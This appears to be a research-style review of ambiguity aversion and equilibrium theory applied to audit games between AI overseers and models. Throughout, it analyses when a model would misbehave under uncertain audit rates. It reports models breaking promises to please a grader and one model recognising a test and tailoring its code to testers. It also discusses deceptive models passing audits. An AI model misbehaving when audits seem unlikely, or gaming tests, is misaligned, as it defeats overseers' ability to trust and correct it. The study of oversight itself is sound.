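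Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, doubts that choices of this kind can reveal ambiguity aversion without a more detailed model. He gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet urn gambles with prizes from $0 to $3 and three levels of ambiguity. The language model wrote an assessment of each gamble and then chose among two to four of them, 300 times at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random its output is. Helzner assumed that it picks option i with probability

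exp(sUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sUⱼ),

where Uᵢ is the option's expected utility under the model's own beliefs, and s measures how reliably it picks the best option. At s = 0 it chooses at random. The estimate of s for GPT-4o fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest, while Claude showed no clear trend.

Helzner says we can learn nothing about ambiguity aversion from these figures. The formula can fit an ambiguity-averse model with a high s and pessimistic beliefs about the ambiguous gambles, and treat any remaining mismatch as noise. Separating ambiguity aversion from pessimistic beliefs and noise would take a decision rule with its own parameter for ambiguity attitude. Tak and colleagues, by contrast, use the share of choices for the known urn as an index of ambiguity aversion. Helzner's objection seems right for their one-colour prompt. It is weaker against Bini and colleagues,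 whose questions rule out a single pessimistic belief as the explanation and whose models' answers contained no visible noise.

Pessimistic beliefs and ambiguity aversion can lead to the same choices between lotteries but different behavior under audit. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) offered models a choice between a stated chance of winning $100 and a chance described only in words. GPT-5-Mini treated "likely" as equivalent to a 50% chance and "possible" as equivalent to only 4%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 46% and 4%. Suppose an overseer tells such a model that an audit is "possible". If the model takes the word to mean 4%, it misbehaves, because deterrence in the running example requires an audit rate of 25%. If the model takes the word to mean anything from 4% to 50% and follows maxmin, it uses 4% to value a prize but 50% to value a punishment, so it gives the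 same answer about the lottery but behaves when told an audit is possible.

There appears to be no published Ellsberg test of the frontier models of late 2026. The closest evidence on somewhat newer models concerns choices with known odds. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people and with an ideal maximiser of expected payoff. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with the maximiser's at 0.86 to 1, while those of leading conversational models correlated at below 0.5. Ge and colleagues think training for mathematical reasoning accounts for much of this difference. Bini and colleagues had found that larger and newer models had more human-like preferences, and suspected that training on human feedback was the cause. Their models, however, predate most training for mathematical reasoning. That training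 might eventually remove ambiguity aversion too, although the reasoning models that Tak and colleagues tested still had it.

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Conversational models changed their choices considerably, and reasoning models changed theirs moderately. A model that learns about audits from its own record also has a history instead of stated odds, so tests with stated odds may be a poor guide to its behavior.

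### Whether a trained model has beliefs

A set of priors describes beliefs, and it is not obvious that a trained model has beliefs. For game theory, it may be enough that information about the other player changes the model's behaviour as a belief would.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this for beliefs about a grader, the automated process that scores a model's work in training. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other these preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how a model responds, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

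The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The experiment used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training. For a late snapshot, the copy taught that the grader rewards task completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy taught that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as reinforcement learning continued, which suggests that payoff-based games may describe heavily trained models better than lightly trained ones.

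Some models also drew inferences from what they had learned. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favours a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must favour that style too, and adopted it. This looks a lot like a belief, at least in the sense a game requires.

Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a model may disbelieve them or recognise a test. GPT-5.5 recognised a test and wrote the code it thought the testers wanted. Urn questions have a similar problem, because Ellsberg's paradox is in many textbooks and a model may just repeat the standard answer.

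The experiment changed what the grader rewards but not how sure the model was about it. To test for ambiguity aversion, an adaptation could have one copy of the model learn from documents that an overseer checks 20% of answers, and another that the rate is somewhere between 5% and 35%. In the running example, the first copy should misbehave, while the second should behave if it follows maxmin. But the second copy might also behave because it simply estimates a high rate. To rule this out, researchers could add a task in which being checked earns a bonus. An ambiguity-averse copy would act as if the rate were 35% when a check hurts it and 5% when a check helps it, and no single estimate of the rate would explain both.

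There is some reason to expect models to show little ambiguity aversion towards familiar overseers. Suppose training pairs a model equally often with the lax and strict auditors of the earlier example, without revealing which is present. Misbehaving then yields more reward on average, so training on average reward favours it and gives no special weight to the worst case. Any caution the model learned from human text or feedback would have to persist despite this pressure, or would appear mainly with unfamiliar overseers.

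### People with unknown odds

Ellsberg's paper also describes an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. People tend to prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but they also tend to prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". In both cases they pick the bet with a known probability of winning, which is 1/3 in the first case and 2/3 in the second.

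In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an investment experiment with the same structure. Each of 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three securities, each of which paid out in a different state of the world. One state had a probability of 1/3. The other two had unknown probabilities that added up to 2/3, and a person could avoid the ambiguity by buying equal amounts of the two securities that paid out in those states. Because prices changed from round to round, avoiding ambiguity had a cost, so these choices measure how strong a person's attitude to ambiguity is, which a free choice between urns doesn't.

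For each person and theory, Dembo and colleagues calculated the largest share of each budget at which the person's choices would fit the theory. A score of 0.9 means roughly that the person wasted up to 10% of the budget by that theory's standards. Only 28.6% of people scored above 0.9 for expected utility with equal probabilities for all three states. The researchers then tried the weighted average of worst and best cases described earlier, and a theory that kept the equal probabilities but didn't require expected utility. Using the better of these two scores for each person, 50% scored above 0.9.

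The first alternative fitted 42.9% of the people better, and the second fitted 44.8% of them better. The best-fitting weight on the worst case, α, was usually just above 1/2, the value at which ambiguity makes no difference. So these people were only mildly ambiguity averse on average, and nearly half of them are easier to describe without any ambiguity aversion. Mild aversion often doesn't change behavior. A player with α = 0.55 would still misbehave in the example with the lax and strict auditors, where players stop misbehaving at α = 2/3. Modeling a human overseer as a maxmin player, with α = 1, assumes much more caution than these data support.

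Laboratory games test ambiguity about opponents more directly. In *Granny versus Game Theorist*, Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2008) had people play against a granny, a game theorist or other participants. If the players were ambiguity averse, their choices imply that they found the granny harder to predict than the game theorist. They also chose safer actions in games where ambiguity mattered more. A newly trained model may be like the granny, because its overseer has little basis for predicting how it reasons.

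Kelsey and le Roux (2018), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Decision-Making*, compared games with urn problems. Ambiguity had a larger effect in the games, where participants tended to avoid it, than in the urn problems, where they tended to seek it. If the same people can reverse their attitude between the two settings, a language model's answer about urns is weak evidence about how it would respond to ambiguity about an auditor.

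Games may differ from urn problems in several ways. A player can work out what an opponent stands to gain, and may then either rule out some of the opponent's strategies or suspect that the opponent is hiding something. The urn problem always offers an option with known odds, but a game may not. In matching pennies, for example, the payoffs from heads and tails both depend on what the opponent does. The urn tests on language models also offered only prizes, while an audit can result in a loss.

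### Agents built to plan for the worst

Some researchers have designed ambiguity aversion into learning agents. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives. Its main guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses is true, which is unrealistic when the agent's environment contains other agents as complex as itself. Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as an alternative. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses its policy by maxmin expected utility.

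The main novelty is how the agent learns. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it gives a payoff function f the value

λE_μ[f] + b.

When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent drops them from μ but adds the payoff it would have expected from them to the offset b. Suppose that, in the 90-ball urn, the agent wins 1 if the ball is yellow and can bet on red or black in case it isn't. Before the draw, the agent prefers black, because "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 whatever the ratio of black to yellow. If it then learns that the ball isn't yellow, the offset is y, the original probability of yellow. Black is worth y + (2/3 − y) = 2/3 under every distribution in the set, while red is worth y + 1/3, which can be as low as 1/3. The agent therefore keeps to its plan, whereas it would switch to red if it updated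 each distribution separately and left out the offset.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes a first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent for simple, repeated choices. The agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian learner when its set contained only one distribution. In one test of ambiguity, it chose between two slot-machine arms whose chances of paying out could change at every step. It had only a range for each chance, 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. It always chose the second, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. This is not strong evidence for the method, because a Bayesian who spreads probability evenly over both ranges would choose the same arm, as the paper acknowledges.

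A second experiment had a trap. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to learn which was which. In a "safe" world that was all. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of a reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent treated the two kinds of world as ambiguous, while the Bayesian agents started with a 1% or 99% probability of the risky kind. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for someone who knows the world:

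| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, wrong prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent was much safer than a badly mistaken Bayesian and no safer than a well-informed one in mostly risky worlds. In mostly safe worlds, its caution greatly increased its regret. The regret figures imply that each run had 100 choices and that each pull of the trapped arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe. They also imply that in a safe world the cautious agent typically chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100. Because it avoided the better arm, it could not learn that the arm was harmless.

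The same figures show how wrong the Bayesian's prior had to be. Once an agent knows which arm gives a reward more often, choosing that arm gains 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. An agent that considers only the next pull should avoid it if the probability of a risky world is above 0.4 / (0.4 + 9.6) = 4%. A Bayesian that started with a 10% probability of a risky world would have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The experiment is good evidence against confident priors about disasters, but weaker evidence for giving up priors altogether.

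The paper also tests the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent found the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy. That ability is useful against an opponent that anticipates its choices, but the result doesn't show how the agent handles ambiguity, because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

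### Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

Critics' best example is the 90-ball urn. In each pair of bets, a yellow ball gives the same result whichever bet the player chose, a loss in the first pair and a win in the second. The choice matters only if the ball is red or black, and in those cases both pairs offer the same choice. A player who prefers red in one pair and black in the other is changing their preference because of the yellow result, which their choice can't affect. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, one of the foundations of expected utility theory. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that accepting such choices as rational leads to absurd behaviour elsewhere, including a willingness to turn down free information.

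Defenders reply that yellow is relevant because adding it to the bet on black turns unknown odds into known ones, which a player who cares about guarantees has a reason to value. On this view, appealing to the sure-thing principle assumes the point in dispute. Helzner notes another reading, by the philosopher Isaac Levi, in which the player has no settled ranking of the bets and so violates no principle about how rankings should fit together.

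A trader could exploit an ambiguity-averse player that considers each bet separately. The maxmin player in the earlier two-urn example values a $100 bet on either colour at $30. If it owned one bet on each colour and sold them for $31 apiece, it would have $62 instead of a certain $100. A maxmin player that considers everything it owns would refuse the first sale, because it would give up a certain $100 for $31 and a bet it values at $30.

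The case for ambiguity aversion is stronger when an opponent may have produced the evidence. Suppose an overseer thinks a model is either honest, or able to recognise audits and dishonest the rest of the time. Deploying the model gains 1 if it is honest and loses 20 if it is not, so the overseer should deploy only if the probability of dishonesty is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. Clean audits are equally likely in both cases, so they never change a Bayesian's estimate of that probability. A Bayesian who starts at 2% will deploy the model and one who starts at 10% will not, however many clean audits they see. An overseer who has no basis for choosing between 2% and 10% can use the whole range instead, and under maxmin would not deploy.

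A critic can answer that the range is no better justified than the number. If it ran from 1% to 4%, the overseer would deploy, and if it ran from 0 to 100%, the overseer would never deploy anything. Ambiguity aversion also doesn't protect against a danger that nobody thought of. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the trap because its designers had included risky worlds in its set. In both examples, much of the protection that defenders credit to the decision rule comes from having thought of the danger.

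Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation of Ellsberg's results partly reconciles the two sides. In everyday life, whoever offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged them, so people learn to avoid such bets and then wrongly apply the habit to a laboratory urn. But the habit is useful to an overseer dealing with a possibly deceptive model. Maxmin seems most defensible there, particularly if a mistake would do far more harm than unnecessary caution. It is a poor general policy for an overseer with reliable evidence and many small decisions to make.

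What is rational for the model may be bad for the overseer, so whether the overseer should want the model to be ambiguity averse is a separate question. In the earlier examples, aversion kept a model honest in an audit but stopped an AI from asking for help. The trait may also be easy to change. When Tak and colleagues added a pattern associated with sadness to the internal activations of Qwen3-4B, it chose the unknown urn more often, whereas a prompt telling it to act sad made it choose that urn slightly less often. An overseer that relies on a model's ambiguity aversion would need to retest it after further training, preferably in a game against an opponent.

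## Choosing an equilibrium concept, and why the choice decides the answer

A decision rule specifies how a player acts given a set of priors, but in a game those priors are about another player who is also choosing. An equilibrium concept limits what each player may believe about the other, and economists have proposed several such limits. In the audit game, one allows a model to behave perfectly even though nobody audits it, and another allows it to behave worse than in the Nash equilibrium.

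The definitions and general theorems below come from economics, and the solutions of the audit game are calculated directly from the earlier payoffs. In the Nash equilibrium for those payoffs, audits occur 25% of the time and good behaviour 80% of the time. Players follow maxmin unless otherwise stated.

### Doubting a correct prediction

Dow and Werlang (1993), in *Nash equilibrium under knightian uncertainty*, which appeared in a journal the following year, proposed an equilibrium for two players who doubt their predictions of each other. They used capacities, and Lo (1995), in *Equilibrium in Beliefs Under Uncertainty*, restated the definition for sets of priors. Let Bᵢ be player i's set of priors about what the other player, j, will do. The two sets form a Dow–Werlang equilibrium if each player i has a set of actions Eᵢ such that:

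- at least one prior in Bⱼ puts all its weight on Eᵢ, and no prior in Bⱼ puts all its weight on a smaller part of Eᵢ;
- every action in Eᵢ has the highest worst-case payoff available to player i, given Bᵢ.

Eᵢ contains the actions that j predicts, all of which are best responses. The other priors in Bⱼ represent j's doubt and can put weight on any action.

Suppose the model predicts that the auditor won't check, but gives this prediction only weight 1 − A, so it considers audit rates from 0 to A. Misbehaving is worth 1.5 − 2A in the worst case and behaving is worth 1, so the model behaves if A is at least 0.25. The auditor predicts good behaviour with doubt B, so it considers misbehaviour rates from 0 to B. At worst, a check finds nothing and loses 0.2, while not checking gives 0, so the auditor never checks, however large B is. Both predictions are right, so good behaviour without audits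 is a Dow–Werlang equilibrium, although Nash equilibrium rules it out.

Dow and Werlang proved that an equilibrium exists for any degree of uncertainty. For contaminated beliefs the argument is short. If player i predicts that j will play π, with doubt A, an action s is worth

(1 − A) × (expected payoff of s under π) + A × (lowest payoff s can give).

These are the expected payoffs of an ordinary game in which each payoff is moved a fraction A of the way towards the worst payoff that the same action can give. That game has a Nash equilibrium by Nash's theorem, and the equilibrium strategies are the predictions.

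In the audit game, the model's doubt affects only its payoff from unchecked misbehaviour, which falls from 1.5 to 1.5 − 2A. At A = 0.1 this payoff is 1.3, and the model is indifferent if it predicts an audit rate of 1/6. Its doubt widens this prediction to a set of audit rates from 0.15 to 0.25. For any A below 0.25, the model's set runs from 0.25 − A to 0.25, and the auditor's set of misbehaviour rates runs from 0.2 to 0.2 + B, provided B is less than 0.8. Small doubts therefore give sets with the Nash value at one end. When A exceeds 0.25, the only equilibrium with contaminated beliefs has the model always behaving and the auditor never auditing.

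### Allowing doubt only about best responses

Lo objects that Dow and Werlang's equilibrium makes little use of the fact that the opponent is also a player. Lo showed that two rational players who are completely ignorant of each other satisfy the definition, so neither has to know anything about the other's beliefs or rationality. In the audit game, this is the objection raised earlier about audits that a confident auditor would never order.

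Lo's own concept, which he calls a beliefs equilibrium, restricts the whole set. Let BRⱼ(Bⱼ) be all the strategies of player j, mixed ones included, with the highest worst-case payoff under j's set of priors. For two players, the condition is

Bᵢ ⊆ BRⱼ(Bⱼ),

and the same with i and j exchanged. Every prior that a player holds must describe a best response by the other. Existence is immediate, because a Nash equilibrium satisfies the condition with one prior in each set.

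In the audit game, the model responds to the highest audit rate it considers possible, which must be exactly 0.25. If that rate were higher, the model would always behave, so the auditor would expect only good behaviour and never check. The only audit rate the model could then consider possible is 0, which is a contradiction. If the highest rate were below 0.25, the model would always misbehave and the auditor would always check, so the only possible rate would be 1, which is also a contradiction. The auditor responds to the lowest misbehaviour rate it considers possible, because checking is least worthwhile at that rate, and the same reasoning fixes it at 0.2.

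Nothing fixes the other ends of the sets, so the model may consider audit rates down to 0, and the auditor may consider misbehaviour rates up to 100%. If actual play lies within these sets, audit rates can be anything up to 25% and good behaviour anything up to 80%, so perfect behaviour without audits is no longer an equilibrium. For example, the auditor might check 10% of answers while the model misbehaves on half of them. The auditor then catches misbehaviour in 5% of answers, as in the Nash equilibrium, but misses it in 45% instead of 15%. The auditor doesn't check more because, for all it knows, the model misbehaves only 20% of the time, and at that rate a check only breaks even.

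Lo proved that every two-player beliefs equilibrium contains a Nash equilibrium, which here is the pair 0.25 and 0.2. An observer of a single round therefore can't tell ambiguity-averse players from ordinary ones. Lo also proved that all doubt disappears in games that players can solve by repeatedly deleting dominated strategies, and in two-player games with a single Nash equilibrium in which each player strictly prefers its equilibrium strategy. The audit game is neither kind, because its only Nash equilibrium leaves both players indifferent.

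With a third player, a beliefs equilibrium need not contain a Nash equilibrium. In Lo's example, two prisoners choose whether to cooperate, and the third player is nature, which determines how much a lone defector gains. For illustration, suppose each prisoner gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 6 or 1, depending on the state of nature. The state that would give one prisoner 6 for defecting alone would give the other 1. If both prisoners put the probability of each state between 0.3 and 0.7, defecting alone is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5 in the worst case, less than the 3 from cooperating, so both cooperate. Under any single shared probability, at least one of them would expect 3.5 or more from defecting alone, and so would defect. Ambiguity makes both better off here because each prisoner evaluates defection with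 a different worst case.

### How much the model knows about the auditor

Lo proved that players' beliefs satisfy his condition if the players know one another's payoffs, rationality and beliefs. This assumes a lot of knowledge. In an audit, for example, the model would have to know what the auditor expects it to do.

Klibanoff (1996), in *Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games*, offers something in between. In his basic equilibrium, each player has a strategy and a set of priors. The strategy is a best response to the set, and the set contains the strategies that the other players actually use. If every set has one member, this is Nash equilibrium, so existence again follows from Nash's theorem. If every set contains all possible strategies, each player uses a maximin strategy. A stricter version also removes from the sets any strategy that could not be a best response if everyone's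 rationality were common knowledge, which in practice means repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies.

In the audit game this rules out nothing, because checking is sensible for an auditor that expects misbehaviour, and misbehaving is sensible for a model that expects no checks. The model can therefore behave well because it might be audited, even if no audits happen and it is certain that the auditor is rational. It only has to be unsure what the auditor expects. This seems a fair description of a model facing an unfamiliar overseer, and it answers much of Lo's objection.

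The answer depends on audits sometimes being worthwhile for the auditor. If a check lowered the auditor's payoff by 1.2 and a catch raised it by only 1, checking would always be worse than not checking. A model that knew this, and knew the auditor was rational, could rule out audits and would misbehave. Under Dow and Werlang's original concept, however, a sufficiently doubtful model would still behave.

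### Choosing unknown odds on purpose

In the concepts so far, the ambiguity is in a player's beliefs about the other player. Sass (2013), in *Ellsberg Games and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity*, a doctoral thesis that builds on joint work with Frank Riedel, lets players create ambiguity by basing their actions on a draw from an urn whose contents are only partly specified. For example, an auditor might check an answer when it draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, of which between 10 and 25 are red. Neither the auditor nor the player being audited knows the exact number.

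Formally, player i's strategy is a closed, convex set Pᵢ of mixed strategies, and its payoff is

Uᵢ(P₁, …, Pₙ) = min uᵢ(p₁, …, pₙ) over all p₁ in P₁, …, pₙ in Pₙ.

The sets form an Ellsberg equilibrium if no player can raise this minimum by choosing a different set.

Every Nash equilibrium is also an Ellsberg equilibrium. Suppose that exact strategies p₁*, …, pₙ* form a Nash equilibrium and that player i replaces pᵢ* with a set Q. Player i's payoff is then the lowest value of uᵢ(q, p*₋ᵢ) for any q in Q, where p*₋ᵢ stands for the others' strategies. Since pᵢ* is a best response, none of these values is above uᵢ(pᵢ*, p*₋ᵢ), so player i gains nothing by switching to Q. Conversely, if exact strategies form an Ellsberg equilibrium, no player gains by switching to any set, including a set with one member, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium and therefore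 an Ellsberg equilibrium.

The audit game has other Ellsberg equilibria. When the auditor's highest possible audit rate is 0.25, the model's worst-case payoff is 1 whatever set it chooses. When the model's lowest possible misbehaviour rate is 0.2, the auditor's worst-case payoff is 0 whatever set it chooses. So any range of audit rates whose maximum is 0.25 forms an equilibrium with any range of misbehaviour rates whose minimum is 0.2. These are the same ranges as in Lo's concept, but here they describe the players' devices instead of their opinions.

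It is easier to imagine an overseer using such a device than a model using one. Decerf and Riedel (2020), in *Purification and disambiguation of Ellsberg equilibria*, justify Ellsberg equilibria without assuming that players use actual urns. They prove that, in games with two players and two actions each, these equilibria are limits of equilibria in slightly altered games where the players have private information. The proof extends Harsanyi's justification of ordinary mixed strategies.

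### What the auditor is afraid of

The auditor in these examples loses only when it checks, so its worst case is always a wasted check. Real overseers usually worry more about the violations they miss. Suppose the auditor also loses 4 for each violation it misses, its other payoffs are unchanged, and it expects the model to behave, with doubt B. In the worst case, a check is still worth −0.2, but not checking is now worth −4B, so the auditor checks once B exceeds 0.05.

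The auditor then checks every answer, and even a model with no aversion to ambiguity behaves. So either an averse model or an averse auditor can lead to perfect behaviour. The model's doubt makes audits unnecessary, whereas an auditor with enough doubt loses 0.2 per answer on checks that find nothing. If both have enough doubt, the auditor still checks everything, although the model would have behaved without audits.

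The figure of 0.05 assumes that the auditor has to pick one action, as in Dow and Werlang's concept. Suppose it can check with probability a, and the model misbehaves with probability m. The auditor's expected payoff is

−0.2a − (4 − 5a)m,

which doesn't depend on m when a = 0.8. An auditor that can randomise checks 80% of answers once B exceeds 0.04 and none below that. Lo explains the difference by the order in which a player thinks events happen. If the opponent has already acted, a coin toss evens out the player's payoffs across the possibilities. If the player tosses the coin first, the opponent's action is still uncertain afterwards, and maxmin alone doesn't determine what the toss is worth. An auditor that samples finished answers acts last, so 0.04 seems the better figure for it.

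The auditor's losses also reverse the prediction of Lo's concept. The highest audit rate is still 0.25, and at rates this low the auditor does worse as misbehaviour rises, so it responds to the highest misbehaviour rate it considers possible, not the lowest. Checking breaks even when the misbehaviour rate is 4%, so the model behaves at least 96% of the time, rather than exactly 96% as in this version's Nash equilibrium.

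The reversal can happen even when the Nash equilibrium stays the same. Suppose the auditor loses 4 for every violation, caught or not, perhaps because checks come after the harm. A check still changes the auditor's payoff by the same amount as in the original game, so the Nash equilibrium doesn't move. But the worst case is now a high rate of misbehaviour. If the auditor estimates good behaviour with doubt B, not checking is worth −4B and checking is worth −0.2 − 3B, so the auditor checks once B exceeds 0.2.

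| What the auditor loses | Good behaviour in Nash equilibrium | Good behaviour in Lo and Ellsberg equilibria | Auditor with one fixed action checks a model it expects to behave if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per check | 80% | at most 80% | never |
| also 4 per missed violation | 96% | at least 96% | B is above 0.05 |
| also 4 per violation, caught or missed | 80% | at least 80% | B is above 0.2 |

Klibanoff noticed the same effect in a coordination game, where adding a bonus that depended only on the opponent's action did not affect any Nash equilibrium but changed how ambiguity-averse players behaved. An analyst using these concepts therefore has to specify losses that they could omit from a Nash analysis.

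### When a maximin strategy removes the exposure

If the auditor that loses 4 per missed violation checks 80% of answers, ambiguity doesn't affect it, because its expected payoff is −0.16 however often the model misbehaves. Sass calls a strategy whose expected payoff doesn't depend on the opponent's behavior an immunization strategy.

One of her examples is matching pennies with a larger prize. The matcher wins 3 if both coins show heads, wins 1 if both show tails and loses 1 otherwise. If the matcher shows heads with probability P and the opponent with probability Q, the matcher's expected payoff is 6PQ − 2P − 2Q + 1. At P = 1/3, the terms with Q cancel, so the expected payoff is 1/3 whatever Q is. If Q can be anywhere from 1/4 to 1/2, heads and tails each have a worst-case expected payoff of 0, so the mixture is better than either.

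A player with two actions can find such a mixture if its actions have opposite weaknesses, meaning that each does worse against a different action of the opponent. Let the first action pay a or b against the opponent's two actions, and let the second pay c or d. The player has to choose its first action with probability p such that

p(a − b) = (1 − p)(d − c).

A solution strictly between 0 and 1 exists only if a − b and d − c have the same sign. A player can also be immune to ambiguity without mixing if one action gives the same payoff whatever the opponent does. In the original audit game, the model is immune if it behaves, but the auditor can be immune only by never checking, which is not reassuring for the overseer.

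An immunization strategy is a maximin strategy if the game has a Nash equilibrium in which the opponent's mixture gives all of the player's own strategies the same payoff, v. The immunization strategy earns v against this mixture, and its payoff doesn't depend on the opponent's play, so it always earns v. No other strategy can guarantee more, because every strategy earns v against the mixture. The player can therefore secure its Nash payoff without predicting what the opponent will do. Without this condition, an immunization strategy may not be maximin, as when it always pays 1 and another action always pays at least 2.

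A player's payoff can still depend on its opponent's behaviour when it plays a maximin strategy. The auditor that loses 4 for every violation, caught or missed, gets −0.2 if it checks and the model behaves, and −3.2 if it checks and the model misbehaves. If it doesn't check, it gets 0 or −4. Always checking is its maximin strategy, but its payoff still depends heavily on the model. Misbehaviour is the worst case for both of its actions, and Klibanoff proved that mixing two strategies never helps a maxmin player if the same prior is worst for both. This auditor needs better information or a way to reduce the harm.

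### Optimism, unknown types and unknown payoffs

Several other concepts change one ingredient of those above. Klibanoff mentions that Eichberger and Kelsey, and separately Marinacci, extended Dow and Werlang's equilibrium to more than two players. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (Crespi, Radi and Rocca, 2020) explains that Marinacci's "ambiguous games" also allow for optimism, with optimistic players emphasising the higher payoffs and pessimistic players the lower ones.

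Optimism makes the unaudited equilibrium harder to sustain. Suppose the model expects no audits but has doubt A about that expectation, and that it handles the doubt by giving weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. Misbehaving is then worth 1.5 − 2αA, so the model behaves only if αA is at least 0.25. A model with α = 0.55, about as averse as the people in the investment experiment described earlier, behaves only if A is at least 0.45. If α is below 0.25, no amount of doubt will make the model behave.

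In *Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors* (Kajii and Ui, 2004), players know what each type of opponent does but not which type they face, so the ambiguity is about types rather than strategies. Each player receives a private signal, updates its set of priors about the state of the world, and then chooses the action with the best worst case. Kajii and Ui define one equilibrium for players who can randomise and another for players who choose a single action while others remain unsure which one, and prove that both exist in finite games.

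This gives the unaudited equilibrium a firmer basis. Suppose some auditors are bound by policy to check every answer, while others adjust their checks to what they find. If the model's beliefs put the probability of facing a bound auditor anywhere from 0 to A, and the other auditors don't check a model that behaves, the audit rate again lies between 0 and A. The model behaves once A reaches 0.25. Lo's objection no longer applies, because each audit rate in the set comes from auditors acting as they actually would.

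Types bring a new difficulty, since theorists disagree about how a player should update a set of priors. A version of one of Kajii and Ui's examples, adapted to audits, has an auditor that loses 4 per missed violation and knows that 2% of answers contain one. Without further information it doesn't check, because checks only pay above 4%. Now a monitor gives each answer a high or low reading. Violations produce the two readings equally often, but nobody knows how often honest answers produce each. After a high reading, the probability of a violation is

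0.01 / (0.01 + 0.98s),

where s is the unknown share of honest answers with high readings. This can be anything from 1% to 100%, and the same is true after a low reading. An auditor that updates every prior, and must either check or not, therefore checks all answers whichever reading it sees. Under another rule that Kajii and Ui discuss, it keeps only the priors that made the reading most likely. It then puts the probability at 1% and checks nothing. A monitor that nobody has calibrated could thus be worse than no monitor, depending on the updating rule.

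In the robust games that Crespi and colleagues study, players are unsure of their payoffs and maximise the payoff they can guarantee. If the auditor knows only that a check costs between 0.1 and 0.3, it plans for 0.3, and the model misbehaves 30% of the time in equilibrium instead of 20%. Crespi and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium is always an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game without the uncertainty, meaning that no player could gain more than ε by switching strategy. If the true cost is 0.2, the auditor could gain 0.075 per answer by checking every answer, so ε is 0.075. Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, goes further and makes the solution itself a convex set of distributions, which may be correlated between players.

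### Whether the theory predicts too little

A theory with this many equilibria may seem able to explain anything. Lo makes this complaint about Dow and Werlang's concept, which has a continuum of equilibria in every game, but his own concept also has a continuum in the audit game. Klibanoff's basic equilibrium is even less restrictive. With the original payoffs, it allows any level of good behaviour when there are no audits. Even if the model always misbehaves, the auditor may not check it, because the auditor can't rule out that the model is mostly honest.

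Klibanoff's concept still rules out many outcomes. If the auditor checks at all, every misbehaviour rate it considers possible must be at least 20%. Those rates include the true one, so the model must actually misbehave at least 20% of the time. Every audit rate the model considers possible must then be at most 25%, and so must the actual rate. Records showing that the auditor checked 10% of answers and the model misbehaved on 5% would contradict the theory for these payoffs. Such records might come from an auditor that has committed to an audit rate or that loses more from violations than the analyst assumed.

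The analyst can remove much of the remaining freedom by fixing the amount of doubt before solving the game. Hartmann and Kelsey (2024), in *Location Invariance and Games with Ambiguity*, propose that shifting a set of priors to different probabilities leaves its ambiguity unchanged, so a range of audit rates from 0 to 0.1 is as ambiguous as one from 0.15 to 0.25. The analyst can then set the widths A and B and let the equilibrium determine where the ranges lie. In the original audit game with contaminated beliefs, setting both widths to 0.1 gives a unique equilibrium, with audit rates from 0.15 to 0.25 and misbehaviour rates from 0.2 to 0.3. This prediction is still a range, but data could contradict it.

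Klibanoff also points out that ambiguity can vary while the payoffs stay the same, so an experimenter could show some players a record of their opponent's past games and withhold it from others. Such a test could distinguish the concepts in the audit game. A model that behaves only because it doubts that audits have stopped should misbehave once it sees a long record with no audits. Under Lo's concept, better information narrows both ranges and brings behaviour closer to 80%, which can only be an improvement with the original payoffs.

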